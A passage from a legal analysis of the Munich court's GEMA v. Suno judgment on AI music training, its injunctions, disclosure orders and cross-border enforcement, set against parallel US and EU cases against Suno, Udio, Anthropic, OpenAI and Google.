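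On 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld that ruling. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with their owner, so its use was not fair.

ROSS's search engine returned only passages from judicial opinions, which are free for anyone to use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* reports that ROSS stressed in its appeal that the engine had "produced only non-infringing outputs", but its fair use defence still failed. The Munich court's distinction is therefore limited, because infringing outputs may defeat a fair use defence, but a developer can also lose without them.

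*ROSS* could matter for GEMA because Suno trained on songs to sell a service that makes songs. A court that follows *ROSS* might find the purposes similar even if no output resembled an existing song. Chhabria had also suggested in a footnote that a model designed to make works that compete with its training data would be harder to defend. But ROSS's engine was not generative AI, and Suno can argue that people use its generator to create new music, while ROSS only wanted to replace Westlaw.

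American commentators disagree about *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. Madigan, writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, argues that the decision's fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance, which usually favours broad fair use, thinks the court did the doctrine "a disservice" (*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026).

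*Concord v. Anthropic* is closer to the Munich case because it concerns songs and similar outputs. The publishers have asked the judge to find that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs both by training on them and in Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Because these are separate claims, a court could decide them differently. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports Anthropic's response that training was fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear in the outputs.

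At a hearing on 21 October 2026, Judge Lee seemed open to treating "mash-up" lyrics as possible fair use, according to the legal news service Law360 (*Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs in the case (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). The Munich judges avoided this difficulty by looking at only six recordings.

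As of early November, a New York judge had not yet ruled on fair use in the lawsuits that the *New York Times* and other publishers have brought against OpenAI, in which publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The US government supports OpenAI and told the court that training on protected texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

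The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, proposed a middle position in a brief in the same case. It thinks training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Although the brief concerns pages that ChatGPT looks up rather than text its model has memorised, it shows how a court could rule against an output without ruling against the training.

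Before the *ROSS* appeal, Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) described a developing consensus among American judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. That consensus would help Suno less than it helps OpenAI or Anthropic, because Suno's model has a single purpose, the same one as the recordings it was trained on.

### The American test for an injunction

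GEMA's American claim was mainly for an injunction. Under American copyright law a court "may" grant one but does not have to. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the Supreme Court set out four things a claimant must show, and American courts apply the same test to copyright:

1. The claimant has suffered irreparable harm.
2. Damages and other ordinary legal remedies cannot make up for it.
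3. The balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction.
4. An injunction would not harm the public interest.

German courts normally grant an injunction once a claimant has proved an infringement and a risk of repetition, so this kind of discretion is less familiar to them. The Munich judges pointed out that German courts do weigh fairness in other contexts. Since 2021, for example, German patent law has expressly excluded injunctions that would cause disproportionate hardship.

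The court found irreparable harm because nobody can undo the unlicensed use, and because GEMA cannot know how many similar recordings other users have generated. It reasoned that damages would cover only past harm. On the balance of hardships, it noted that Suno could avoid the injunction by taking a licence, which GEMA was willing to grant, and that Suno had obtained the songs unfairly. It also found that the public would not suffer, because other companies can offer generators that are licensed or do not infringe.

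Suno replied that the claim was moot because it had finished training the two versions. Under American law, a defendant that stops voluntarily must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to start again, and the judges said Suno had not shown this.

GEMA's willingness to grant a licence makes the second requirement harder to meet, because if GEMA would accept money for the use of the songs, money may be an adequate remedy. The judges answered that a licence also sets how long, where and how a company may use a song, which damages do not. In *eBay*, the Supreme Court rejected any general rule that an owner willing to license cannot get an injunction. GEMA's position is therefore defensible, but an American judge might have wanted more evidence of harm that money could not repair.

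A more serious problem is that the judges justified the injunction largely by the recordings that Suno's existing models might still generate, but the order based on American law does not stop those models from generating the six songs for American users. It prohibits only copying the songs for training in the United States.

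## The court's orders, their enforcement and the appeal

The Munich court banned all four acts for all six songs, but its orders on disclosure and damages cover only four. The table lists the orders and the security GEMA must provide to enforce them before the judgment is final.

| Order against Suno | Songs | Place of the acts | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop copying the songs to train a music model | 6 | United States | €150,000 |
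| Stop storing them in such a model | 6 | Germany | €150,000 |
| Stop communicating them to the public by offering the model or generator | 6 | Germany | €150,000 |
| Stop copying and communicating altered versions like the six recordings | 6 | Germany | €150,000 |
| Disclose the infringing acts and revenue; liability for damages | 4 | Both countries | €70,000 |
| Pay for a newspaper notice | – | – | €10,000 |
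| Pay €5,049.70 in legal fees, with interest, and the costs of the case | – | – | 110% of the amount |

Under the German text of LG München I's judgment, Suno may not carry out the banned acts, itself or through others, without GEMA's consent. The court can punish each breach with a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention, which for a company means detaining its managers. Any fine goes to the state, not to GEMA.

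The newspaper notice would fill a quarter of a page in the weekend edition of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Suno argued that the case had already received enough publicity. The judges answered that the outcome matters to every author whose work a developer has used for training. GEMA may publish the notice only within six weeks after the judgment becomes final, so the €10,000 security for enforcing this order early makes little sense.

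The legal fees are for GEMA's warning letter of January 2025. Suno complained that the letter was too superficial for it to trace the alleged infringements. The judges disagreed, because the letter listed the songs and linked to the generated recordings.

### Disclosure and damages

The court declared Suno liable for damages but did not set the amount. GEMA cannot collect any damages until it has calculated a sum and either agreed on it with Suno or obtained another judgment. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*, citing Reuters, reported less precisely that Suno must pay damages.

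For that calculation, Suno must disclose its revenue and the number and extent of its infringing acts, including which parts of the songs it used. The judges understood revenue to cover all of Suno's income. But subscribers pay for the generator as a whole, so the total won't show how much Suno earned from "Daddy Cool". German law also lets a rightsholder claim the licence fee that reasonable parties would have agreed on, which may be easier to estimate.

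GEMA could learn more from the number of infringing acts than from the revenue. To count the infringing outputs, Suno would have to search its users' recordings for the four songs, which would give GEMA the first evidence of how often ordinary users obtain them. The two sides could still argue about how similar a recording must be to one of the songs to infringe.

The four songs are "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". The other two are excluded from damages because their co-author Frank Mertens had not signed GEMA's agreement, and any payment must go to all the co-authors. The authorisation from Marian Gold and Bernhard Lloyd covered only injunctions. Disclosure is limited to the same four songs because its purpose is to help GEMA calculate damages.

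Both orders also cover the training in the United States. In the English translation of Munich Regional Court I's judgment, the order on damages appears to list only the German acts, but the list is there to limit the claims about those acts to the period since 1 July 2023. GEMA asked for information about the training without any time limit, and the judges granted both claims about the training. The lack of a time limit matters because Suno began collecting the songs in the first half of 2023.

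Damages for the German acts require fault, and the judges found Suno at least negligent. For the American acts, they noted that US copyright law grants damages without fault. A claimant there can seek its actual loss and the infringer's profits, or choose a sum within a range set by statute. GEMA has not claimed such a sum.

The disclosure order for the American acts needed an unusual legal basis. American copyright law gives claimants no separate right to information, because the two sides exchange evidence through discovery. German procedure has no discovery, but German copyright law gives claimants a right to information. Combining American copyright law with German procedure would therefore have left GEMA with neither discovery nor a right to information, although either legal system alone would have given it the information. To avoid this result, the judges applied the German principle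 of good faith by analogy.

Suno objected that German courts make such adjustments only where foreign judges would investigate the facts themselves, but the Munich court cited decisions that go further. Its solution is sensible, but it favours GEMA in one respect. American discovery would also have required GEMA to disclose documents, and the Munich court had refused to make it produce its contracts with partner organisations.

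### What Suno has to change

The court did not tell Suno how to comply, and it did not order Suno to destroy the model or the training data, which GEMA had not asked for. Suno can comply by no longer using these six songs or by getting a licence, since the bans apply only to acts without GEMA's consent. GEMA, though, says the ruling confirms that AI providers must pay creators.

To comply with the ban on American training copies, Suno must keep the six songs out of future training data. This includes every cover version, remix and live recording, because they also contain the compositions. A search by title would miss mislabelled uploads, so Suno would probably need software that recognises melodies.

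The ban on storage covers only models in Germany, so Suno could comply by moving the model abroad, but not by adding a filter. If Suno's April 2026 statement that it no longer kept any weights in Germany is true, it already complies.

The judges disregarded that statement as too late. They had allowed Suno to file another brief after the hearing, but only on certain points, and its brief of 7 April went beyond them. The judges saw no reason to reopen the hearing. In any case, Suno could move a model back to a German server as easily as it had moved one away.

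It is less clear what Suno must do about offering the generator to German users. Retraining the model without the six songs would solve the problem but cost a great deal. Blocking German users would also work, but Suno would lose that market. A filter would cost less but might not be enough, because the judges held that Suno communicates the songs by giving users access to them, even if nobody retrieves one. Suno could argue that a filter removes that access if it reliably stops the songs from reaching users.

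A lyrics filter would probably not be reliable enough, since Roh and colleagues got past Suno's by using nonsense lyrics that sound like the originals. Comparing each finished recording with the six melodies would be safer, and would also help Suno comply with the ban on similar outputs. The software would only have to check for six melodies, but it would have to recognise them in a new key, tempo and arrangement.

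The ban on copying and storage refers to versions 3.5 and 4. But German courts generally extend an injunction to later acts that are the same in substance, so Suno cannot escape it just by changing the version number. The judges wrote that GEMA should not have to bring a new lawsuit for every partial use or altered version of a song. If a newer model still stores "Forever Young" on a German server, the ban probably covers it.

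GEMA would have to prove that the newer model contains the song. GEMA's original test may no longer work, because Suno now blocks well-known lyrics. This filter could make a breach of the storage ban harder to detect even if the song is still in the model.

### Enforcement in Germany

GEMA can enforce the orders before the judgment becomes final if it provides security, and it can choose which orders to enforce. Enforcing all four bans would require €600,000 in security, which protects Suno against losses if a higher court overturns the judgment.

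Under German procedural law, a claimant who enforces a judgment before it is final must compensate the other side for the resulting losses if a higher court overturns it, even if the claimant did nothing wrong. If GEMA forced Suno to block its German users and Suno then won on appeal, GEMA could owe far more than the €150,000 security for the lost subscriptions. Suno can also ask the appeal court to suspend enforcement during the appeal.

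Enforcing disclosure early would probably carry less financial risk, and GEMA could use the figures in negotiations. Suno would have good reason to resist, because it could not take the information back if it won an appeal. GEMA has apparently not said publicly whether it has provided any of the security.

If Suno broke a ban, GEMA would apply to the same Munich court for a fine and would have to show that Suno was at fault. A €250,000 fine would be minor for Suno, which takes in that much in less than half a day at the revenue it reported in February 2026, but the court can impose further fines for new breaches.

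### Enforcement in the United States

Germany cannot itself enforce the judgment in the United States, and no treaty obliges American courts to do so. Enforcement there therefore depends mainly on state law. Most states, including Suno's home state of Massachusetts, have statutes based on a uniform act for recognizing foreign judgments that award money.

GEMA has little to collect under such a statute so far. The Munich court set an amount only for legal fees, not for damages, and left the costs of the case to a separate calculation. The uniform act excludes fines and other penalties, so an American court would be unlikely to enforce a fine payable to the German state.

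A later judgment for a specific amount of damages would have better prospects. Suno did not contest the Munich court's jurisdiction over its acts in Germany, so it would have difficulty doing so later in an American court. Damages for the training are more doubtful, because Suno objected to the Munich court's jurisdiction over the training from the start, and American courts apply their own standards to decide whether a foreign court had jurisdiction.

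Suno could also argue that the judgment violates American public policy. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2022), a US publisher made this argument against a French award of €2 million over photographs of Picasso's works, because French law has no fair use defence. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected the argument, partly because it doubted that fair use would have protected him. GEMA's position would be stronger in one respect, because the Munich court did apply fair use. An American court would not normally refuse recognition merely because it disagreed with the result.

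The injunction against training in the United States is the hardest order to enforce there. The uniform act does not cover injunctions. An American court may enforce one out of comity but does not have to. It would have good reason to hesitate here, because enforcement would impose a German court's view of American law on what an American company does at home. A federal court in Massachusetts is also hearing the record companies' lawsuit over Suno's training.

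In practice, GEMA would have to enforce the ruling in Europe. The Munich court can fine Suno for copying the songs in America and collect the fine from Suno's assets in Germany, such as money that payment companies owe Suno. In *Realchemie v. Bayer* (2011), the Court of Justice held that other EU countries must also enforce such fines in private disputes. But GEMA would first have to find out that Suno had copied the songs again, and it cannot inspect the training data.

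### Whether Suno appealed

Suno said on the day of the ruling that it was considering an appeal, but it is unclear from public sources whether it filed one. It had one month from receiving the full written judgment to appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court. The written judgment was available by 13 August, according to SKW Schwarz, so the deadline probably passed in September.

There is little evidence on whether Suno has appealed. RAUE, the law firm that represented GEMA, said when it announced the result that the judgment was not yet final. A copy of the judgment printed from Bavaria's official database, Gesetze Bayern, on 7 September lists no appeal court, whereas the entry for the OpenAI ruling does. But the deadline for appealing may not have passed by then, and the database may not show a new appeal immediately. If Suno let the deadline pass without appealing, the judgment is final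 and GEMA no longer has to provide security to enforce it.

In a German appeal, the higher court normally accepts the lower court's findings of fact unless there are specific reasons to doubt them, and it admits disputed new evidence only under strict conditions. Suno would probably struggle to introduce measurements of its weights that it could have presented at the first trial. It would do better to argue that the judges should have appointed an expert, because that argument concerns a mistake by the court and does not depend on evidence Suno failed to provide.

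### Why the court did not ask the Court of Justice

Suno had asked the Munich judges to suspend the case and refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A national court can do this if its decision depends on what EU law means. A first-instance court may choose whether to refer, but a court whose decision nobody can appeal must refer any open question of EU law that matters to the result.

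The judges refused to refer questions to the Court of Justice. They said that court had already explained reproduction and communication to the public often enough, and that Suno had misdescribed the decisions it relied on. They also saw no need to ask about the text and data mining exception, because the copies in the model fell outside it.

That last reason is circular. Whether the exception covers a song that remains in a trained model is itself a question about what the exception means, and the judges had acknowledged that German scholars disagree about it. They could have defended the refusal more simply by pointing to their second ground for rejecting the exception, Suno's unlawful access to the songs, and to the considerable delay a referral would have caused.

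Referring the question to the Court of Justice of the EU would have helped other developers and rightsholders more than the two parties. That court's answer would apply throughout the EU, while a German court's reading of the exception does not bind courts in France or Spain.

### *Like Company v. Google*

The Court of Justice already has its first case about generative AI, *Like Company v. Google* (C-250/25). Like Company, which runs several news websites in Hungary, sued Google over answers the Gemini chatbot gave between June 2023 and May 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The company complains that Gemini answered a user with a long summary containing parts of an article. It says it lost traffic and advertising income because the summary was so complete that the user no longer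 needed to visit the website, according to Nasz Dziennik's *UE/ Opinia rzecznika TSUE* (2026).

A court near Budapest suspended the case and asked four questions:

1. Does the chatbot's answer make the publisher's article available to the public?
2. Does training a language model on such articles involve reproduction?
3. If so, does the text and data mining exception allow it?
4. Does an answer containing parts of an article reproduce it, and is the chatbot's provider responsible?

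In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar left the second and third questions unanswered, partly for lack of evidence about Gemini's training data and partly because, he wrote, training is not an "online use" of a press publication. Like Company was relying on the special right that EU law gives press publishers, which covers only online uses. GEMA relies on ordinary copyright, which has no such limit.

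He warned that some of his views on training were provisional. Like the Munich judges, he considered the trained model separately from the copying before and during training. He also examined the exception under the three-step test, an international rule that limits exceptions to copyright, and found that training neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harms rightsholders. Suno could cite this finding to defend training in general, but it lost in Munich over the songs that remained in the model.

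Szpunar's main advice concerns Gemini's retrieval of articles from the web while it answers a question. He thinks this may infringe the publisher's right if Gemini obtains an article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, or if its answer repeats the article's protected wording instead of only reporting the facts. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, stresses that the facts themselves remain free to use.

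GEMA can compare the paywall in the example with YouTube's rolling cipher, since both are technical barriers. Suno can answer that a paywall keeps out readers who have not paid, while anyone can play the six songs on YouTube.

Schrepel (2026) criticises the opinion's economic reasoning in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. He counts 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them unsourced. He says no competition authority has confirmed the central assumption, that publishers can bargain with companies like Google. A right to refuse is of little use to a publisher that cannot bear the consequences of refusing. Songwriters are in a somewhat better position because GEMA negotiates for them collectively.

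The Court had been expected to rule in September 2026, but it did not yet have Szpunar's opinion by then. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation since the opinion. Judgments usually follow an opinion by several months, so a decision in 2027 is likely.

The answer to the first question could affect GEMA's failed claim that Suno made the songs available. But a ruling against Google would not necessarily help GEMA, because Gemini can fetch a particular article whenever a user asks for it, while GEMA's testers had to repeat their prompts to get a recognisable song. It would help if the Court also explained how reliably a system must deliver a work to count as making it available.

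## The record companies' lawsuits against Suno and Udio

The biggest record companies sued Suno seven months before GEMA did. On 24 June 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Massachusetts and Uncharted Labs, the company behind Suno's competitor Udio, in New York. Their American trade association, the RIAA, coordinated the two lawsuits. Warner has since settled with both companies, and Universal with Udio.

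The remaining claims concern the same kind of copying as the American part of the Munich case. But the record companies are suing over recordings, while GEMA sued over compositions, so the companies can't use the argument that won GEMA the fair use dispute.

### What the labels accuse Suno of

In UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 25 August, the labels make three claims against Suno:

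- It copied recordings made since February 1972 to train its models.
- It did the same with older recordings, which a separate federal statute protects.
- It circumvented YouTube's rolling cipher to get them.

The record companies cite Suno's outputs only as evidence that Suno trained on their recordings. They do not claim that the outputs infringe their rights, but reserve the right to make that claim if discovery shows that an output "directly or indirectly" recaptures part of a recording.

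The labels got these outputs in much the same way as GEMA did. They entered a song's original lyrics with a description of its style, and sometimes added the artist's name.

| Song | Similar outputs | Closest match described |
|---|---|---|
| "Johnny B. Goode" (Chuck Berry) | 29 | Nearly the whole melody of the first two lines |
| "Rock Around the Clock" (Bill Haley) | 10 | Four opening lines, with many identical notes |
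| "Great Balls of Fire" (Jerry Lee Lewis) | 10 | The leap up to the word "great" |
| "The Thrill Is Gone" (B.B. King) | 6 | The notes of the title phrase |
| "I Got You (I Feel Good)" (James Brown) | 1 | The melody of one phrase |

Most of these matches are shorter than the ones in Munich, and the labels do not say how many prompts they needed. A leap on a single word proves very little. The examples would also support a songwriter's claim better than they support the labels'. A model can learn a melody from any cover version, so an output that follows the tune of "Johnny B. Goode" suggests that Suno copied the composition from somewhere, but not necessarily from Chuck Berry's record.

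A better example is an output that opens with the "CashMoneyAP" tag, a short sound that the producer of that name puts on his tracks, although the prompt did not mention him. A cover version would be unlikely to include his tag, so the model probably learned it from his own recordings.

The labels need such clues less than in 2024, because Suno (2026) admitted in its answer that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings and had taken audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free downloading program. It did not confirm that the labels' recordings were among them, whereas in Munich it accepted that it had trained on all six songs.

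AI Musicpreneur's *RIAA Udio copyright case* reports that Udio admitted in April 2026 to scraping YouTube. But according to *Udio admits in court it scraped audio*, Udio's filing mentions only "publicly available sources".

### Why an imitation does not infringe a recording

Section 114(b) of the US copyright statute limits the right in a recording to the sounds captured on it. A new recording made entirely of other sounds does not infringe that right, however closely it imitates the old one.

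If a hotel band records "Daddy Cool", imitating the bass, strings and voices of the Boney M. record as exactly as it can, it needs a licence for Frank Farian's composition. The owner of the Boney M. recording has no claim, because the band's version contains no sounds from that recording. The owner could sue if the band had instead sampled two bars of it.

The output that GEMA filed for "Daddy Cool" is much like the hotel band's record. Suno's model generated new voices and instruments that follow the old tune, so a songwriter can object to the output but a record company probably cannot. German law also allows people to imitate a recording with sounds of their own. The two cases differ on this point mainly because GEMA holds rights in songs, while the record companies hold rights in recordings.

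It is less clear how section 114(b) applies to an output that sounds very close to a particular recording. Suno would say that its model generates new sounds every time. The labels could answer that an MP3 player also rebuilds music from numbers, and nobody doubts that an MP3 file captures the original recording. If an output reproduced a singer's breaths and the crackle of the original tape, those sounds would be hard to call independent. None of the labels' examples reproduces a recording in that much detail, although the producer's tag might, depending on how closely it matches the recorded tag.

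The Munich judges avoided this problem because a melody is the same work whoever sings it.

### Fair use when no output infringes

Section 114(b) also affects the fair use dispute. Suno describes its training as "a back-end technological process, invisible to the public", that results in a new, non-infringing product. On this view, copying recordings to make lawful imitations is like Accolade's copying of Sega's programs to make compatible games.

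The same defence failed in Munich because GEMA had six infringing outputs, which distinguished its case from *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The labels cannot make that distinction as long as they allege no infringing outputs, so an American judge could agree with everything the Munich court wrote about fair use and still rule for Suno.

The record companies rely mainly on harm to their market. They say people who would have licensed a recording, for example for a film or an advertisement, can now generate a sound-alike at almost no cost. They also say generated songs will flood the market and take listeners and royalties away from human musicians. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* failed to prove this kind of harm, and the judge in *Bartz* rejected the idea altogether. Suno is particularly exposed to the argument because it generates songs that compete directly with existing ones.

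The labels also argue that they are losing licence fees for AI training, a claim GEMA chose not to make. Both Californian judges considered this argument circular, because a developer owes such a fee only if the training is not fair use. But Suno has since bought licences from other music companies, so it can no longer argue that there is no market for such licences.

Suno also argues in its defence that the labels are misusing their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music, and that any infringement was innocent. The claim of innocence is hard to reconcile with a remark the labels quote from an early investor, who said he probably would not have invested if Suno had started out with licences from record companies.

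### The stream-ripping claims

The labels added the claims about YouTube's rolling cipher later. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*, they first asked to add one against Suno in September 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

Both judges let the claims go ahead but did not decide whether the cipher controls access to the recordings, as the statute requires, or only controls copying. In New York, Hellerstein refused on 15 April 2026 to dismiss the claim against Udio (*Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). The labels had compared YouTube with DVDs. American courts have held that breaking a DVD's encryption circumvents an access control, even though anyone who buys the disc may watch it on a licensed player. Udio replied that YouTube's cipher works differently.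 Hellerstein wrote that he could not settle this without more facts.

The comparison supports the argument that permission to hear a song on YouTube does not include access to the file. But it is weakened by the fact that the DVD industry gave its keys only to licensed manufacturers, while YouTube gives every ordinary browser what it needs to find the file.

In Massachusetts, Judge F. Dennis Saylor allowed the claim against Suno on 18 August. He noted that it was not yet clear how the downloading programs work and that they might reach the files in an authorised way. Suno now also argues that the labels have no standing to bring this claim because the alleged circumvention did not injure them.

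Both judges were much more cautious than the Munich court, which treated the question as settled. Hellerstein's order came three and a half months before the Munich judgment, but the German judges did not cite it on this point.

The labels argue that fair use is no defence to circumvention, so Suno could owe them money for the downloads even if a court rules that its training was fair use.

### The extra recordings and the damages

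The labels are seeking up to $150,000 for each recording Suno infringed and up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. The original suit covers 560 recordings, so damages for infringement could total at most $84 million.

The labels then tried to add 61,026 more works, which they had identified with the audio-fingerprinting service Audible Magic. Saylor refused on 18 August because adding so many would delay a ruling on fair use, which he expects to settle most of the case. He pointed out that the labels could file a separate suit, and they did so on 18 September, listing 60,202 recordings (PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026)).

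Similarly, in New York, Hellerstein refused around the start of July to let Sony add more than 30,000 works to the 333 already in its suit against Udio, according to Todd (2026) in *Litigator of the Week Runners-Up and Shout-Outs*. Sony responded with a second lawsuit, Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports.

The statute gives courts wide discretion in setting damages. The usual minimum is $750 per work, but a court can award as little as $200 if the infringement was innocent. The maximum applies only to wilful infringement.

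| | 560 recordings | 60,202 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| At $200 each | $112,000 | $12 million |
| At $750 each | $420,000 | $45 million |
| At $150,000 each | $84 million | $9.03 billion |
| Circumvention, at $2,500 per recording | $1.4 million | $151 million |

The $9 billion exceeds the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno in June 2026. Courts rarely award the maximum for tens of thousands of works, but the possibility gives the labels considerable leverage in settlement talks. The circumvention claim is worth much less, unless a court counts several acts for each recording.

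### Settlements and new products

Only Sony is still suing both companies.

| | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Two lawsuits | Settled in late 2025 |
| Sony | Two lawsuits | Two lawsuits |
| Warner | Settled on 25 November 2025 | Settled in late 2025 |

Udio changed its product more drastically. When it settled with Universal in October 2025, it stopped users from downloading their songs. The two companies also announced a licensed service that would keep the music on Udio's platform, where it would not compete with the labels' recordings on Spotify.

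Suno kept downloads but capped how many its subscribers can make each month. It signed further deals with the music company BMG and, on 8 September 2026, with the distributor Believe. The next day it launched its version 6 models and retired all earlier ones, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno had agreed in its settlement with Warner to retire the earlier models. These include versions 3.5 and 4, which GEMA had sued over.

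The companies have published few of the terms. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reports that the partner labels get a share of Suno's revenue and decide how much of it to pass on to artists. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal in June over money from AI settlements (Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026)).

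Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, says the company trained version 6 from scratch on licensed music and user data, and used nothing from Universal or Sony. The user data record which of two generated songs a user preferred. In their second suit, Universal and Sony argue that Suno found an indirect way to train the new models on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). The preference data could be one such way, because earlier users chose between songs made by models trained on unlicensed recordings. But a preference between two songs carries far less information than the songs themselves.

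A label's licence also does not necessarily cover the composition. Alphaville released "Forever Young" on a Warner label. Even if Warner has licensed that recording to Suno for training, Suno still needs permission to use the composition. The Munich court banned Suno from copying the composition for training without GEMA's consent.

### Where the cases stand

Neither judge appears to have ruled on fair use by early December 2026. The Massachusetts case was once among the closest to such a ruling, but the court has repeatedly postponed it. In March the deadline for motions to decide the case without a trial was moved to January 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026). On 30 October, Saylor moved it again, to 22 June 2027. A ruling before the second half of 2027 is therefore unlikely.

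On the same day, Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until that ruling (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026). The request has a good chance of succeeding, because Saylor had already written in August that he could pause a parallel case. Tech Times expected a fair use decision in the Udio case in the summer of 2026, but the parties had not finished exchanging documents by July.

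Public sources do not make clear whether anyone has cited the Munich judgment in these cases. The labels' amended complaint, filed 25 days after the ruling, does not mention it, and neither does Suno's answer. A German court's view of fair use does not bind an American judge, and the labels would have to explain why a ruling that depends on infringing outputs helps them. Suno's factual admissions in Munich might be more useful to them.

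The table compares the Munich case with the labels' suits against Suno.

| | *GEMA v. Suno* | Universal and Sony v. Suno |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimants represent | Compositions | Recordings |
| Number of works | 6 | 560, and 60,202 in the second suit |
| Acts at issue | Training, storage in the model, offering the model, outputs | Training and circumvention |
| Law | US law for training, German law for the rest | US law |
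| Role of the outputs | Infringements, and evidence of memorisation and market harm | Evidence of training |
| Evidence about the training data | Suno's admissions | Suno's admissions, discovery and audio fingerprinting |
| The rolling cipher | One argument against Suno's defences | A separate claim |
| Who decides | Professional judges | A judge, and a jury if there is a trial |
| Money | Damages still to be calculated | Up to $150,000 per recording and $2,500 per circumvention |
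| Status | Largely won in July 2026 | Fair use motions due in June 2027 |

### Songwriters, publishers and independent artists

Other claimants are filling the gap left by section 114(b). In the closest American counterpart to GEMA's case, the music publisher Reservoir sued Suno in California on 21 October 2026 over 1,050 compositions, including Joni Mitchell's "Both Sides Now" and Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire". According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026), Reservoir is seeking up to $157.5 million for infringement and almost $29 million more for circumvention and for removing copyright information.

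Unlike GEMA, Reservoir also wants Suno to destroy its copies, including any in its model weights. To grant that, an American judge would have to decide whether a song in the weights is a copy under US law, which the Munich court left open.

Another publisher, Round Hill, sued Suno and Bright Data, which sells data-scraping services, in August. Round Hill puts its damages at around $1 billion or more and has ruled out a settlement. In November, owners of rights in the music of Elvis Presley and Eminem also sued Suno (Chen (2026), in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*).

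Independent artists often own both the composition and the recording, so they can sue over a copied melody too. The country singer Tony Justice leads a proposed class action against Suno that covers outputs as well as training. Suno objected that the artists had not plausibly shown that any output was substantially similar to their songs. On 20 August, Saylor nevertheless let their copyright and circumvention claims continue and dismissed only a claim under Tennessee consumer law, according to MLex's *Suno narrows AI music claims in US* (2026).

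Suno had also argued that the artists could use its public generator to look for infringing outputs themselves, which is what GEMA did. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists' proposed class action against Suno* reports that Saylor treated what the artists can generate now as a separate question from what the generator produced in the past. The distinction is sensible because Suno has since changed its filters and models. The artists may now get evidence from Suno's own records of what ordinary users generated, which the Munich judges never had.

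In May, Hellerstein upheld independent musicians' claim that Udio had circumvented protections on YouTube and Spotify. He dismissed their claim that Udio had made unauthorised adaptations of their songs, but let them try again (MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026)).

If the facts hold up, a newer case against Udio has a clearer example of copying than any of GEMA's. Zachary Bishop, an electronic musician from Iowa who performs as Zanther, sued on 4 December. He says that in August 2025 he entered only "Song in the style of Zanther" and got a track in which about 30 seconds substantially reproduce the chorus of one of his songs (Boles, 2026, *Zanther sues Udio over AI song copies and stream ripping*). The prompt contained no lyrics, so Udio cannot argue, as Suno did in Munich, that the lyrics steered the melody. But this is only one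 output, and no court has yet compared it with the original.

Copyright does not protect a singer's voice or name. The labels' examples include two outputs with voices that they say even a devoted ABBA fan could hardly tell from the band's. Those voices are probably lawful imitations under section 114(b). The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists have therefore filed a proposed class action accusing Suno of exploiting their names and likenesses. *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026) reports that Suno has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech.

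## GEMA's lawsuits and licences for AI companies

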